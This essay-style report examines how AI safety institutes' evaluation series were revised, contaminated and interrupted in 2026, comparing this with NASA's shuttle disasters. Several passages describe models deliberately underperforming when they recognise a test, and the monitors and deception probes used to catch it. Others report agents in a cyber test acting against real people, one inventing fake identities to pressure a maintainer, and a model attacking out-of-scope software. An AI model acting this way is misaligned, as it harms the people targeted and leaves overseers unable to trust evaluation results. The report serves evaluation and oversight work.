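AISI also dated each result by the model's original release, even when it had tested a later checkpoint. Suppose a model scores 20% at its release in January 2024, an update in October raises its score to 30%, and its successor scores 50% in January 2025. If testers use the October version but plot its score at January 2024, the chart shows a rise of 20 points over the year instead of the true 30. This dating method affected some models released before 2025, and AISI acknowledged that it might be underestimating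 the pace of improvement in places.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If it leads a model to underperform, the test will understate the model's ability. In a test of behaviour, a model may behave better than it otherwise would and so look safer than it is. Both errors could grow as models get better at spotting tests.

The direct evidence from the UK institute, AISI, is limited to a few cases in its review of past transcripts. But AISI found that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could underperform subtly when told to. The ability is therefore not new, although a model using it without being told to would be.

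AISI has tried two ways of catching deliberate underperformance. One is a monitor that reads the model's output and written reasoning. The other is a deception probe, a small program trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probe worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitor became less accurate as the tasks got harder. When AISI gave a larger model a complex task with tools, both methods became less accurate. One likely reason is that models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks, which are hard to tell apart from deliberate ones.

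When models saturate a test, testers usually add harder tasks, which makes it difficult to maintain a comparable series. A low score on a new, difficult test could mean that the model can't do the tasks or that it deliberately underperformed, and the available methods are weakest at telling the difference in such cases. Testers could check by running some tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. The gap between the scores would give a rough measure of how much recognizing a test affects a model's performance, and a gap that grew from one model to the next would be a warning about the whole series.

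### Looking for leaked tasks

Contamination is easier to check for when part of a test is secret. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. If a model learned those tasks in training, its score should fall when METR leaves them out.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% time horizons by no more than 5–10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

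Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. METR thought the scores were probably legitimate, although such a large jump on public tasks looks suspicious. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also especially good at other tasks that aim to make a program run better. METR thought the result mostly showed how much a handful of tasks can matter.

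METR is probably right, though outsiders can't verify what Anthropic trained on. When all the tasks of one kind are public, a model that is really better at them shows much the same pattern of scores as a model that has seen the answers. The comparison would be more informative if METR had a private set of research tasks as hard as the public ones.

### How METR repaired its series

METR has revised its whole series of time horizons more than once, and the revisions are a good model for the government institutes. In January 2026 it expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the old ones were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

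METR then ran older models on the new suite. The table shows some of its estimates of the 50% time horizon, in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From GPT-4 1106 to GPT-5, METR's time horizon estimate grew 16-fold on its old test suite and 59-fold on its new one. Comparing GPT-4 1106's estimate from the old suite with GPT-5's from the new one would have shown 25-fold growth, which matches neither result. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one.

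Rerunning the old models made the series consistent, but it didn't settle which growth rate is right. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new suite measures something slightly different. METR considered the new suite better overall and accepted the change. The time people need for the longest tasks is also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

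METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, could not have used the scaffold's tools without major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR had to reuse its old estimates for the years before 2023. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both the old and new series, but the early part of that agreement comes from both series using the same estimates for those years.

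A second correction followed on 3 March. METR's method for fitting a curve to each model's results had penalized steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest ones. Flattening the curve moves that crossing further out and makes the horizon too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short, so the mistake made growth look a little too fast. Correcting it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

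When METR published the correction, it also described what else might be wrong, including a strange result for Opus 4.6. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

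An estimate that falls when the results improve should not be relied on heavily. The fall is partly due to saturation, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little evidence to determine the far end of the curve. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would reduce recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the task lengths could matter as much. METR calculated that 80% of its estimated lengths were within a factor of four of the true length, and that it had probably overestimated the longest tasks. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

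These are serious weaknesses, and outsiders know about them because METR published them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the old and new versions of the series together and links to the code and raw data, so anyone can recalculate the trend over the same period with either version. The UK institute's published accounts don't let outsiders run the same check on its change in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months.

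### What an institute would have to keep and publish

To keep scores comparable when its tests change, an institute would need a set of anchor tasks that are private and hard enough to last for several generations of models. The UK institute has something close to this in the 70 cyber tasks it uses to compare new models with old ones, and CAISI has repeated four benchmarks across three reports. For outsiders to check the link between old and new scores, the institutes would also have to publish each model's success rate on each anchor task. They could identify the tasks by code number, without revealing the questions. The joint reports of 2024 included some results for individual tasks, but the UK institute's trends report gave only averages.

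Comparing scores over time depends as much on retesting old models as on keeping old tasks. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it periodically ran its automated and agent tests on sets of publicly available models to create baselines, and both institutes retested older models for their joint reports that year. It is less clear whether this has continued, since CAISI appears to have copied some scores from its May 2026 report into its July one instead of running the models again.

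Developers eventually withdraw closed models, so the institutes' agreements with them would need to cover access to retired models. Open-weight models are easier to keep available, because an institute can store a copy indefinitely. Llama 3.1 405B, which three institutes tested in 2024, could be a permanent reference model for the easier tasks. But old models may not work with new scaffolds, as METR found with GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the institute would have to store the old software too.

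Each new model should also take the tests under two sets of conditions. In a fixed run, which is better for measuring change, testers would use the same scaffold, prompts and token budget as for earlier models. In a best-effort run, which is better for judging danger, they would do everything they could to raise the score. The gap between the two scores shows how much the testers' own work contributes. The UK institute has done part of this in its cyber tests by reporting some results at 2.5 million tokens and others at 50 million. CAISI made a similar comparison when it reported how much GLM-5.2's maths scores dropped without the developer's prompt. The UK institute also has staff tune the scaffold on tasks that don't count towards the score, which stops them from tuning a model to the test itself.

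Publishing both runs would also help with the AI Security Institute's open question about how much elicitation each model should get. Testers should record their prompts and settings as they go. The three institutes that ran the 2024 pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes did this, and their notes let the network's members compare methods and discuss how the differences affected the results.

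Every published series needs version notes that list the exact checkpoint, the test date, whether safeguards were on, and any changes to the tasks, scaffold, budget or scoring. After a major change, the institute should run both versions of the test on several of the same models, as NAEP did with its pupils in 2004. CAISI usefully warned that its expanded censorship questions had made the scores incomparable with earlier ones. The UK institute's notes on checkpoints and safeguards are also useful, but they apply to the trends report as a whole, so readers can't use them to correct any particular result.

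This work requires no new science, but it takes staff and computing power away from testing new models. NAEP postponed its long-term trend assessment twice after 2012, mainly for budgetary reasons. An institute with a few days to test an unreleased model will be tempted to postpone testing the old ones.

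## Where has the record been interrupted?

Running old models again can repair a series after its tests change, but only if the institute got the models in the first place and publishes the scores. In 2026 the public could count on neither. There were four kinds of interruption that year, and they do different amounts of damage:

- No access: the developer doesn't give the institute the model.
- No testing: the institute could test the model but doesn't, for example because its own set-up is unsafe.
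- No publication: the institute has results, but the public can't see them.
- Changed conditions: testing goes on, but in a way that makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of break |
|---|---|---|
| May | US Commerce Department removes web pages about testing agreements | No publication |
| June | US institute reportedly told to stop publishing assessments of leading models | No publication |
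| 28 July | UK institute stops its riskiest cyber tests | No testing |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute | No access |
| By 25 September | White House reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK until US review | Late access or none |
| About 1 October | UK institute resumes most testing with new controls | Changed conditions |
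| 12 October | UK minister says the institute is testing the latest generation | Access at least partly restored |
| 1 December | UK institute publishes cyber range results again, for OpenAI models only | Changed conditions |

### Models the UK institute did not get

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a small group of vetted American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company declined to submit the model to the UK institute but gave it to similar American bodies. Anthropic had never before left the UK institute out of a model's pre-release testing.

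The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about the gap to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He said that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. Outsiders therefore know whether the institute had access to at least these two models.

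Nobody has explained the decision publicly. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for it, but Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story, describes this as unconfirmed. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

A rule limiting the model to American customers doesn't fully explain the gap. Kumari reports that after the June export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. Yet the UK institute was running it in late July. Anthropic had also temporarily stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after its own security incidents, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. That pause might explain a missing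 cyber test, but not a missing biology test or the American bodies' access.

The missing scores are for cyber security and biology, the two subjects in which Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models. The record of behaviour also has a gap. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in the July incident, so its successor was the obvious model to test next.

The institute could fill part of the gap without Anthropic's help. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells more widely, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards in cyber security and biology. A test of Fable 5.1 would show how well those safeguards work, but its refusals would hide some of what the model can do, so the score would be a minimum for Mythos 5.1. To measure the full capability, the institute needs Mythos 5.1 itself,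 and Anthropic has given no date for wider access. If Anthropic keeps a copy, a test in 2027 could still supply the capability score, but it would come too late to find a problem before the first customers used the model.

The second interruption could affect more models. In late September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro named the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies unveiled on 22 September. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The stated aim was to make sure American models were secure before the US shared them with partners.

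A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", while Business Standard calls it a change of policy. The test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier doesn't show which account is right, because American testers may have seen Astra first.

The reported request puts American testing first but doesn't ban British testing. The order still matters for a series of results. If the American review lasts until launch day, the UK institute gets no pre-release test, though it can test the public model later as a customer, with the safeguards on. If the review ends earlier, the order can still distort comparisons between models. Suppose American testers find a jailbreak and the developer fixes it before British testers start. The British result will look better than the result for the previous model, which British testers saw before any such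 fix. Some of the apparent improvement in safeguards would then come from the change in who tested first.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. The only one he named was Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. Argon is Google's, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the announcement was weak evidence that those two companies were supplying models again. (Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access in the first place.)

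Better evidence for OpenAI came in December, when the company said that UK AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. There is no similar public evidence for Anthropic. UK AISI's list of posts up to 26 October has no entry on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, and the December results on the Zero Energy range cover only OpenAI's models. UK AISI wrote that it expected to test other companies' models "in the future", which does not show whether it lacked access to the models or time to test them.

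### The UK institute's own pause

The UK institute, AISI, has also interrupted its own series. It reported that on 28 July, staff stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models after finding that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people. AISI then promised not to resume its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designed tests. On 1 October, it announced that it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume "most evaluation activity". It described this work as a first phase.

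A pause of about nine weeks does little harm to a trend if the models are still available to test afterwards. At the institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, cyber time horizons would grow by a little over a third in nine weeks, and the institute could measure that growth once it resumed testing. The gap in public results was longer. UK AISI's list shows no new cyber capability scores between the Kimi K3 assessment of 23 July and 26 October, and the Zero Energy results came out on 1 December. At the same rate, horizons would nearly double over the four months or so from July to December.

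Some testing continued during the pause. In early September a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week". The institute's published pre-release results on Astra come from a simulated internet. It filled that gap in the public record within the year, publishing results on a full cyber range about three months after the model's release.

Because of the pause, the institute couldn't have run its riskiest cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 straight away even if Anthropic had supplied the model on time. It would therefore be unfair to blame Anthropic for the whole cyber gap, but the pause doesn't explain the lack of biology or safeguard results.

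### What the new controls do to the scores

AISI used to allow open internet access in cyber tests as standard, but now requires staff to justify it for each test. All its other evaluations already had detailed network controls, so this change shouldn't affect the biology or general software results. The new rules could raise or lower cyber security scores.

A model that can no longer download tools may solve fewer tasks than it would have in June, which would lower its score without any loss of ability. But AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Removing broken tasks should raise success rates and reduce rule-breaking, which faulty prompts contributed to in July.

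The new live monitors can block an action while a test is running, so testers have to decide how to count the stopped runs. If the monitor stops 10 of 100 runs and the model succeeds in 45 of the other 90, its success rate is 45% with the stopped runs counted as failures and 50% with them left out. Neither choice is wrong, but switching between them would change the rate by five points even if the model performed the same. AISI reported that the two Astra models solved Zero Energy "in every completed run", so readers would also need to know how many runs were not completed, and why.

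Blocking is a bigger change for behaviour. If the monitor stops an agent at its first attempt to contact a stranger, the agent can't go on to invent fake identities and pressure a maintainer, as Mythos 5 did. Future incidents will therefore look milder in the record. Counting attempts separately from successes would limit this effect.

Zero Energy has a smaller version of the same problem. Help Net Security reports that the range's systems had only security updates from before September 2026. If the institute leaves the range alone, later models' training data may include flaws published since then, and the range will get easier every month. Installing the updates would make the range harder. The institute could keep a frozen copy to measure change and an updated one to judge current danger.

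The old conditions won't return, and they shouldn't, given what happened. To connect the two periods, the institute could rerun Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones" under the new controls. If the results are close to those from the spring, readers can keep comparing results across the two periods. If they are lower, the difference gives a rough correction. Each model had only ten attempts in the spring, so this check would need many more than ten to detect anything but a large effect.

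Developers may impose conditions too. Captain Compliance reports that Anthropic resumed outside cyber testing with new requirements for the testers. If Anthropic's requirements are stricter than OpenAI's, the institute may test the two companies' models in different environments, which would make a gap between their scores harder to interpret.

### What the US institute stopped publishing

In the United States, the interruptions have mostly been to publication. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, without explanation. The removal did not take down any scores, but it made it harder for outsiders to find out which models the institute should have had access to.

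The more serious break came in June, when the administration told the institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to several people familiar with the matter cited in Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped. In November the White House still hadn't answered specific questions about the institute, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

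The July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show that the halt was not total. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions for Chinese ones.

The halt did little to interrupt full public reports on American models, because the US institute hadn't published one since the o1 report of December 2024. The public does stand to lose the scores for American models that appear as comparisons in the institute's reports on Chinese models. Those scores stop at the models in the GLM-5.2 assessment, so readers have no comparable US government scores for Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

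This gap is probably the easiest to fill. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that its testing was continuing as before. Transformer also reports that the institute seems to have tested one of the restricted Anthropic models days before the June export controls took it offline. If so, the scores exist, and the government could release them in a year with the original dates. The first DeepSeek results were still useful when they came out months late. Late results are less useful if the people who ran the tests have left and nobody can explain the settings. Classified results may never be published.

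For some models, the breaks in the British and American records overlap. At least some American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. If the US institute was among them, a government has tested the model but the public can't see the result. If it wasn't, there may be no government result to publish.

### Who the American testers report to

In April 2026 the White House removed the US institute's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency, NIST, has been acting director since, according to the Associated Press.

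The institute's reporting line then began to change. In October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

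Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the institute's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy organisation, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy and executive discretion. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The money would help the record if some of it paid for retesting old models.

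The Associated Press gives no example of anyone changing a finding. But the arrangement would give one office influence over both institutes' results. If the press reports are right, the office that asked companies to hold models back from British testers is run by one of the two men who would supervise the American testers. When the US institute published its scores and methods, outsiders could look for signs of interference by comparing them with other tests. Without publication, they have to trust the people in charge, who have changed several times in a year.

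### How missing models distort a trend

The gaps of 2026 don't look random. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 because of its abilities in cyber security and biology, and the White House request concerned new frontier models. When the most capable models are the most likely to be missing, the series suffers from selection bias and understates what models can do. Random gaps would remove strong and weak models about equally often, making the trend less certain without biasing it.

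The table shows an invented case in which the best model's time horizon doubles every five months. From month 10, its developer no longer supplies it to the institute, so the institute tests the runner-up instead, which is five months behind.

| Month | Horizon of the best model | Horizon of the best model tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 5 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
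| 15 | 8 hours | 4 hours |

An exponential curve fitted to the tested models gives a doubling time of about 8.3 months instead of 5. Officials would think progress had slowed, although only access had changed. If the developer supplied its best model again at month 20, with a horizon of 16 hours, the series would jump fourfold in five months, and people would try to explain a breakthrough that had not happened.

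The bias comes from the change in access. If the leading models had been missing from the start, every horizon in the series would be half its true value, but the doubling time would still be five months. So a series with steady but mediocre access can show the pace of change more accurately than one that loses excellent access halfway through.

Models missing from the UK institute's tests can also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, because the institute can measure the lag only against closed models it has tested. If one closed model reached a certain level in January, another reached it in April and an open-weight model reached it in July, the lag is six months. If the institute had not tested the January model, it would report a lag of three months.

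It is hard to say whether any of this has happened yet. The GPT-6 Astra models may be better than Mythos 5.1 on the cyber ranges, and if so, leaving out Mythos 5.1 didn't lower the best result. In biology, the UK institute has published no update to its comparison with PhD-level experts since 2025, so there is no recent public trend to distort.

Anthropic and outside testers also publish scores, and some of their tests will include both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The missing score could be roughly estimated by adding the difference between the two models on those tests to the UK institute's unpublished or later results for Mythos 5. Any flaws in those tests would carry over to the estimate, and an estimate based on Anthropic's own scores would rely on the company that withheld the model.

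## Does a record of results stop people getting used to them?

Even if there had been no gaps in 2026, and both institutes had tested every frontier model in the same way and published every score, people might still have got used to the results. NASA kept detailed records of the faults that destroyed the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, and in both cases its managers knew about the fault and kept the shuttles flying.

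### What a long record adds

An evaluator that has tested many models can say with some authority that a result is new, as the UK institute did after the July incident.

A record also lets the evaluator choose the comparison, whereas a developer would naturally choose a flattering one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, looked much further behind American models on CAISI's benchmarks than on DeepSeek's own. Readers of only OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra would not have known that the model completed more attacks than its predecessor in the UK institute's simulation.

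A long record also shows how small steps add up and when two rivals make a jump at about the same time, as happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

This helps only if people who can see a change respond to it. NASA's experience is a good test of that assumption because its engineers could see the changes.

### Challenger: the damage became the standard

Allan McDonald recalls in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA "kept very good records of anomalies". McDonald directed the booster rocket project at Thiokol, which built the boosters. The records included damage to the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints between sections of each booster. Every joint had a primary ring and a secondary one as a backup.

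According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Primary ring eroded by 0.053 inches | Did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
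| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Accepted that later flights might have some erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Hot gas past primary rings; first heat damage to a secondary ring | Called the risk acceptable, partly because there was a backup ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | One primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; its secondary ring eroded too | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

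After the 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. The original standard of no damage had become a limit with a margin of five thousandths of an inch. The following year a ring lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The engineers explained that this ring had never sealed, so the calculation didn't apply to it, and that a leak test at higher pressure would catch such a ring in future.

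The managers' reliance on the backup ring is harder to defend. In December 1982 NASA had reclassified the joint because it could not count on the backup ring to seal once the metal parts moved under pressure, yet managers continued to cite the ring as a reason to fly.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, told the Presidential Commission that the launch constraint required staff to check whether new damage was within "our experience base". Every damaged flight that returned safely therefore widened the range of damage that would pass the next check. The commission also found that NASA kept tracking only anomalies outside its earlier experience, so a fault that happened often could drop out of the tracking system.

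Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the decision, is kinder to the engineers. She told Retro Report that after the first damage, the engineers ran tests and thought they knew what had happened, and that the next launch went well. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives a similar account, in which the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

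Vaughan's version is more worrying for AI because it can happen without recklessness, if people simply give too much weight to survival. *Challenger* broke apart on the shuttle's 25th flight. If a fault destroys one flight in 25 on average, there is about a 38% chance that the first 24 will all return safely (0.96²⁴). A developer that releases a model with weak safeguards and sees no attack for a year has similarly poor evidence that the safeguards were good enough.

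NASA's managers also misread the records they had. On the night before the launch, they compared the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings were damaged and saw no pattern. They left out the undamaged flights. When all flights are counted, three of the 20 at 66°F or above had damage, as did all four at 63°F or below. The joint temperature for *Challenger*'s last launch was 31°F. An institute that publishes only its alarming results would create the same problem for readers, who couldn't tell how often similar tests found nothing.

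Reports lost detail as they went up the hierarchy. An 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage became a single chart at the top-level review, with no mention of temperature. The people who decided to launch *Challenger* didn't know the recent history of the O-rings, and the Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

That supports wider publication but doesn't show that publication is enough. In August 1985 NASA headquarters received a briefing that listed every earlier case of erosion. The commission later judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the briefing's conclusion was that it was safe to continue flying, and NASA kept flying.

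### Columbia: the same reasoning with a different part

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes design rules that prohibited debris from coming off the critical zone of the space shuttle's external fuel tank. Yet on the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA replaced more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Cameras recorded insulating foam falling off the tank on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Staff came to describe the foam loss as "in-family", meaning that they had seen it before and believed they understood it, and they treated it as a maintenance job.

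In October 2002 a piece of foam about a foot long came off a space shuttle's fuel tank and hit a booster. NASA had classed every earlier foam loss it knew of from that part of the tank as a formal anomaly, which it had to resolve before the next launch. This time managers ordered a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after the next two missions, the second of which was *Columbia*'s last. One of their reasons for flying was that foam had never caused damage that threatened a flight in 112 missions.

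NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area on the next flight. Its calculation covered only the flights since the last loss it knew of, so it left out three earlier losses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted from the first flight and found that foam had come off that area on about 10% of missions. NASA's baseline had shifted even though it had the old observations on file.

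The 112 flights also included a near-disaster that was counted as another safe return in the argument for flying. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off *Atlantis* and exposed the metal beneath. A thick aluminium plate happened to be at that spot, and the mission's commander later told the board that without it the heat might have burned through.

### A limit that someone else can enforce

An organisation can decide what it will accept before the results come in and still accept worse results later. NASA set two strict standards, no hot gas on the rings and no debris from the tank, and its managers then waived them.

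The people who granted the waivers also had a launch schedule to keep. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent engineering authority, funded from outside the shuttle programme, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant waivers, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. In 1986, the commission on *Challenger* had similarly recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority.

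The standards were also too strict to last. Vaughan's *System Effects* points out that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle, with anomalies in many parts on every mission. A rule that stops every flight will soon be waived routinely. In AI, a ban on releasing any model with a universal jailbreak would have applied to every system the UK institute had tested by the end of 2025. Governments or developers would probably have waived it within weeks. A rule requiring safeguards to withstand expert attack for a set number of hours would be more likely to last, because some developers could meet it.

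The institutes now do most of the independent measuring, but developers set the best-known limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy METR examined for the first edition, in August 2024, used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that should trigger extra protection. Some companies have since updated their policies. Updates can be justified, but a company that can rewrite its own threshold is in much the same position as a shuttle manager who can waive a constraint.

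An institute can't make a developer keep to a threshold, but it can make its own commitments. Before the next model arrives, it could publish the result that would lead it to start intensive testing, and a higher one that would lead it to write to a minister. The minister could promise to reply in public within a month. Even if the reply was that the risk is acceptable, a named person would have said so on a known date and given reasons that people could check later. According to the Presidential Commission, *Challenger* flew without any record of a waiver, partly because staff had marked the O-ring problem as closed five days earlier. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake.

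### The last model, or something fixed

How quickly people get used to results depends partly on what they compare them with. In July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got through the UK institute's simulated company network once in ten attempts. No model had done this until April, but the result already looked mediocre beside those of the leading American models, which did much better on the same network.

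Comparing each model with the last can get people used to bad results, which repeated testing should prevent. It is like asking whether shuttle O-ring damage is within past experience, because the answer depends on how bad the earlier results were. The comparison is still useful for spotting sudden jumps and deciding which models need more work, but it shouldn't be the main result reported.

Human experts and completed cyber ranges don't move in this way, and most people understand them. But each shows progress only until models pass it. Models passed the UK institute's biology experts in early 2024 and kept improving. In December 2025 the UK government announced that AI systems were "now outperforming" PhD-level researchers. That had been true for well over a year, and it would remain true however much further the scores rose.

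Ranges have the same limitation, because completing one stops being news after the first few times. Recording the time and cost of each completion can extend the series for a while, as it did on the Zero Energy range. Testers can also choose the next marker before models reach the current one. If the current marker is the average expert, the next might be the best expert in the sample, then a team of experts, and then a novice who completes a whole laboratory procedure with the model's help.

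None of these markers is a safety limit, though. A model that beats biologists on written questions may or may not be dangerous. The baseline is mainly useful as a point at which people can agree beforehand to stop, think and make a decision. The models passed the biology baseline in 2024 with no public sign that anyone had agreed what should follow.

### Have the results changed any decisions?

There is some evidence that developers act on the institutes' findings, mostly repairs such as the security improvements that OpenAI has credited to its work with both institutes. Developers' safety documents also list vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, as Transformer notes. A listing shows that the developer received the finding and thought it worth admitting, but not that the developer fixed the vulnerability.

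Other claims are broader and less well supported. In December 2025 the UK government said the institute was already helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used, but gave no example. The newspaper Eastern Eye similarly reports that the findings are helping developers strengthen their safety measures, without naming any. Both claims are plausible, since developers would have little reason to keep volunteering models if they learned nothing from the tests. But the two joint reports of 2024, a natural place to describe a fix, mention none.

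There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying a release because of either institute's results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the UK institute's finding that the model sometimes attacked out-of-scope software projects, and it published that finding with the release. The company may have had good reasons for going ahead.

The US government intervened in two releases in the summer of 2026, but the US institute played only a marginal part in either, according to Transformer. The institute's head reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, but the institute's tests appear to have had little influence on the export controls, which came out of a struggle between senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the institute.

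British ministers have used the results mainly as background. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the UK institute's trends report put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the government's thinking. But the government also said the report was not meant to make policy recommendations, so it is hard to trace any decision to it. The institute may have more influence in private. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so findings can reach the prime minister without the long chain of summaries that NASA's engineers had to rely on.

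Legislators have made more visible use of the gaps in the record, in Parliament over Mythos 5.1 and in Congress over the missing American reports. An established series of tests has the modest benefit of making a missing result easier to notice.

The best-documented change so far was to the UK institute's own practice. During the July 2026 incident, staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and the institute's October statement set out tighter controls on such tests. Staff could act without a three-year trend because they had an alert, a plainly unacceptable result and the authority to switch the test off. The institute has no such authority when it finds a problem in a developer's model.

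### Could publishing the results make things worse?

Some people worry that tests give false reassurance, as happened at NASA. To make sure that each O-ring was sealing, engineers raised the air pressure in the leak test, eventually to 200 pounds per square inch. The air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas could reach the rings through those holes. Damage had appeared in the main booster joints on only one of the first nine flights, but according to the Presidential Commission, it appeared on more than half of the missions after the pressure was raised. In the August 1985 briefing, passing this test was nevertheless a condition for calling the shuttle safe.

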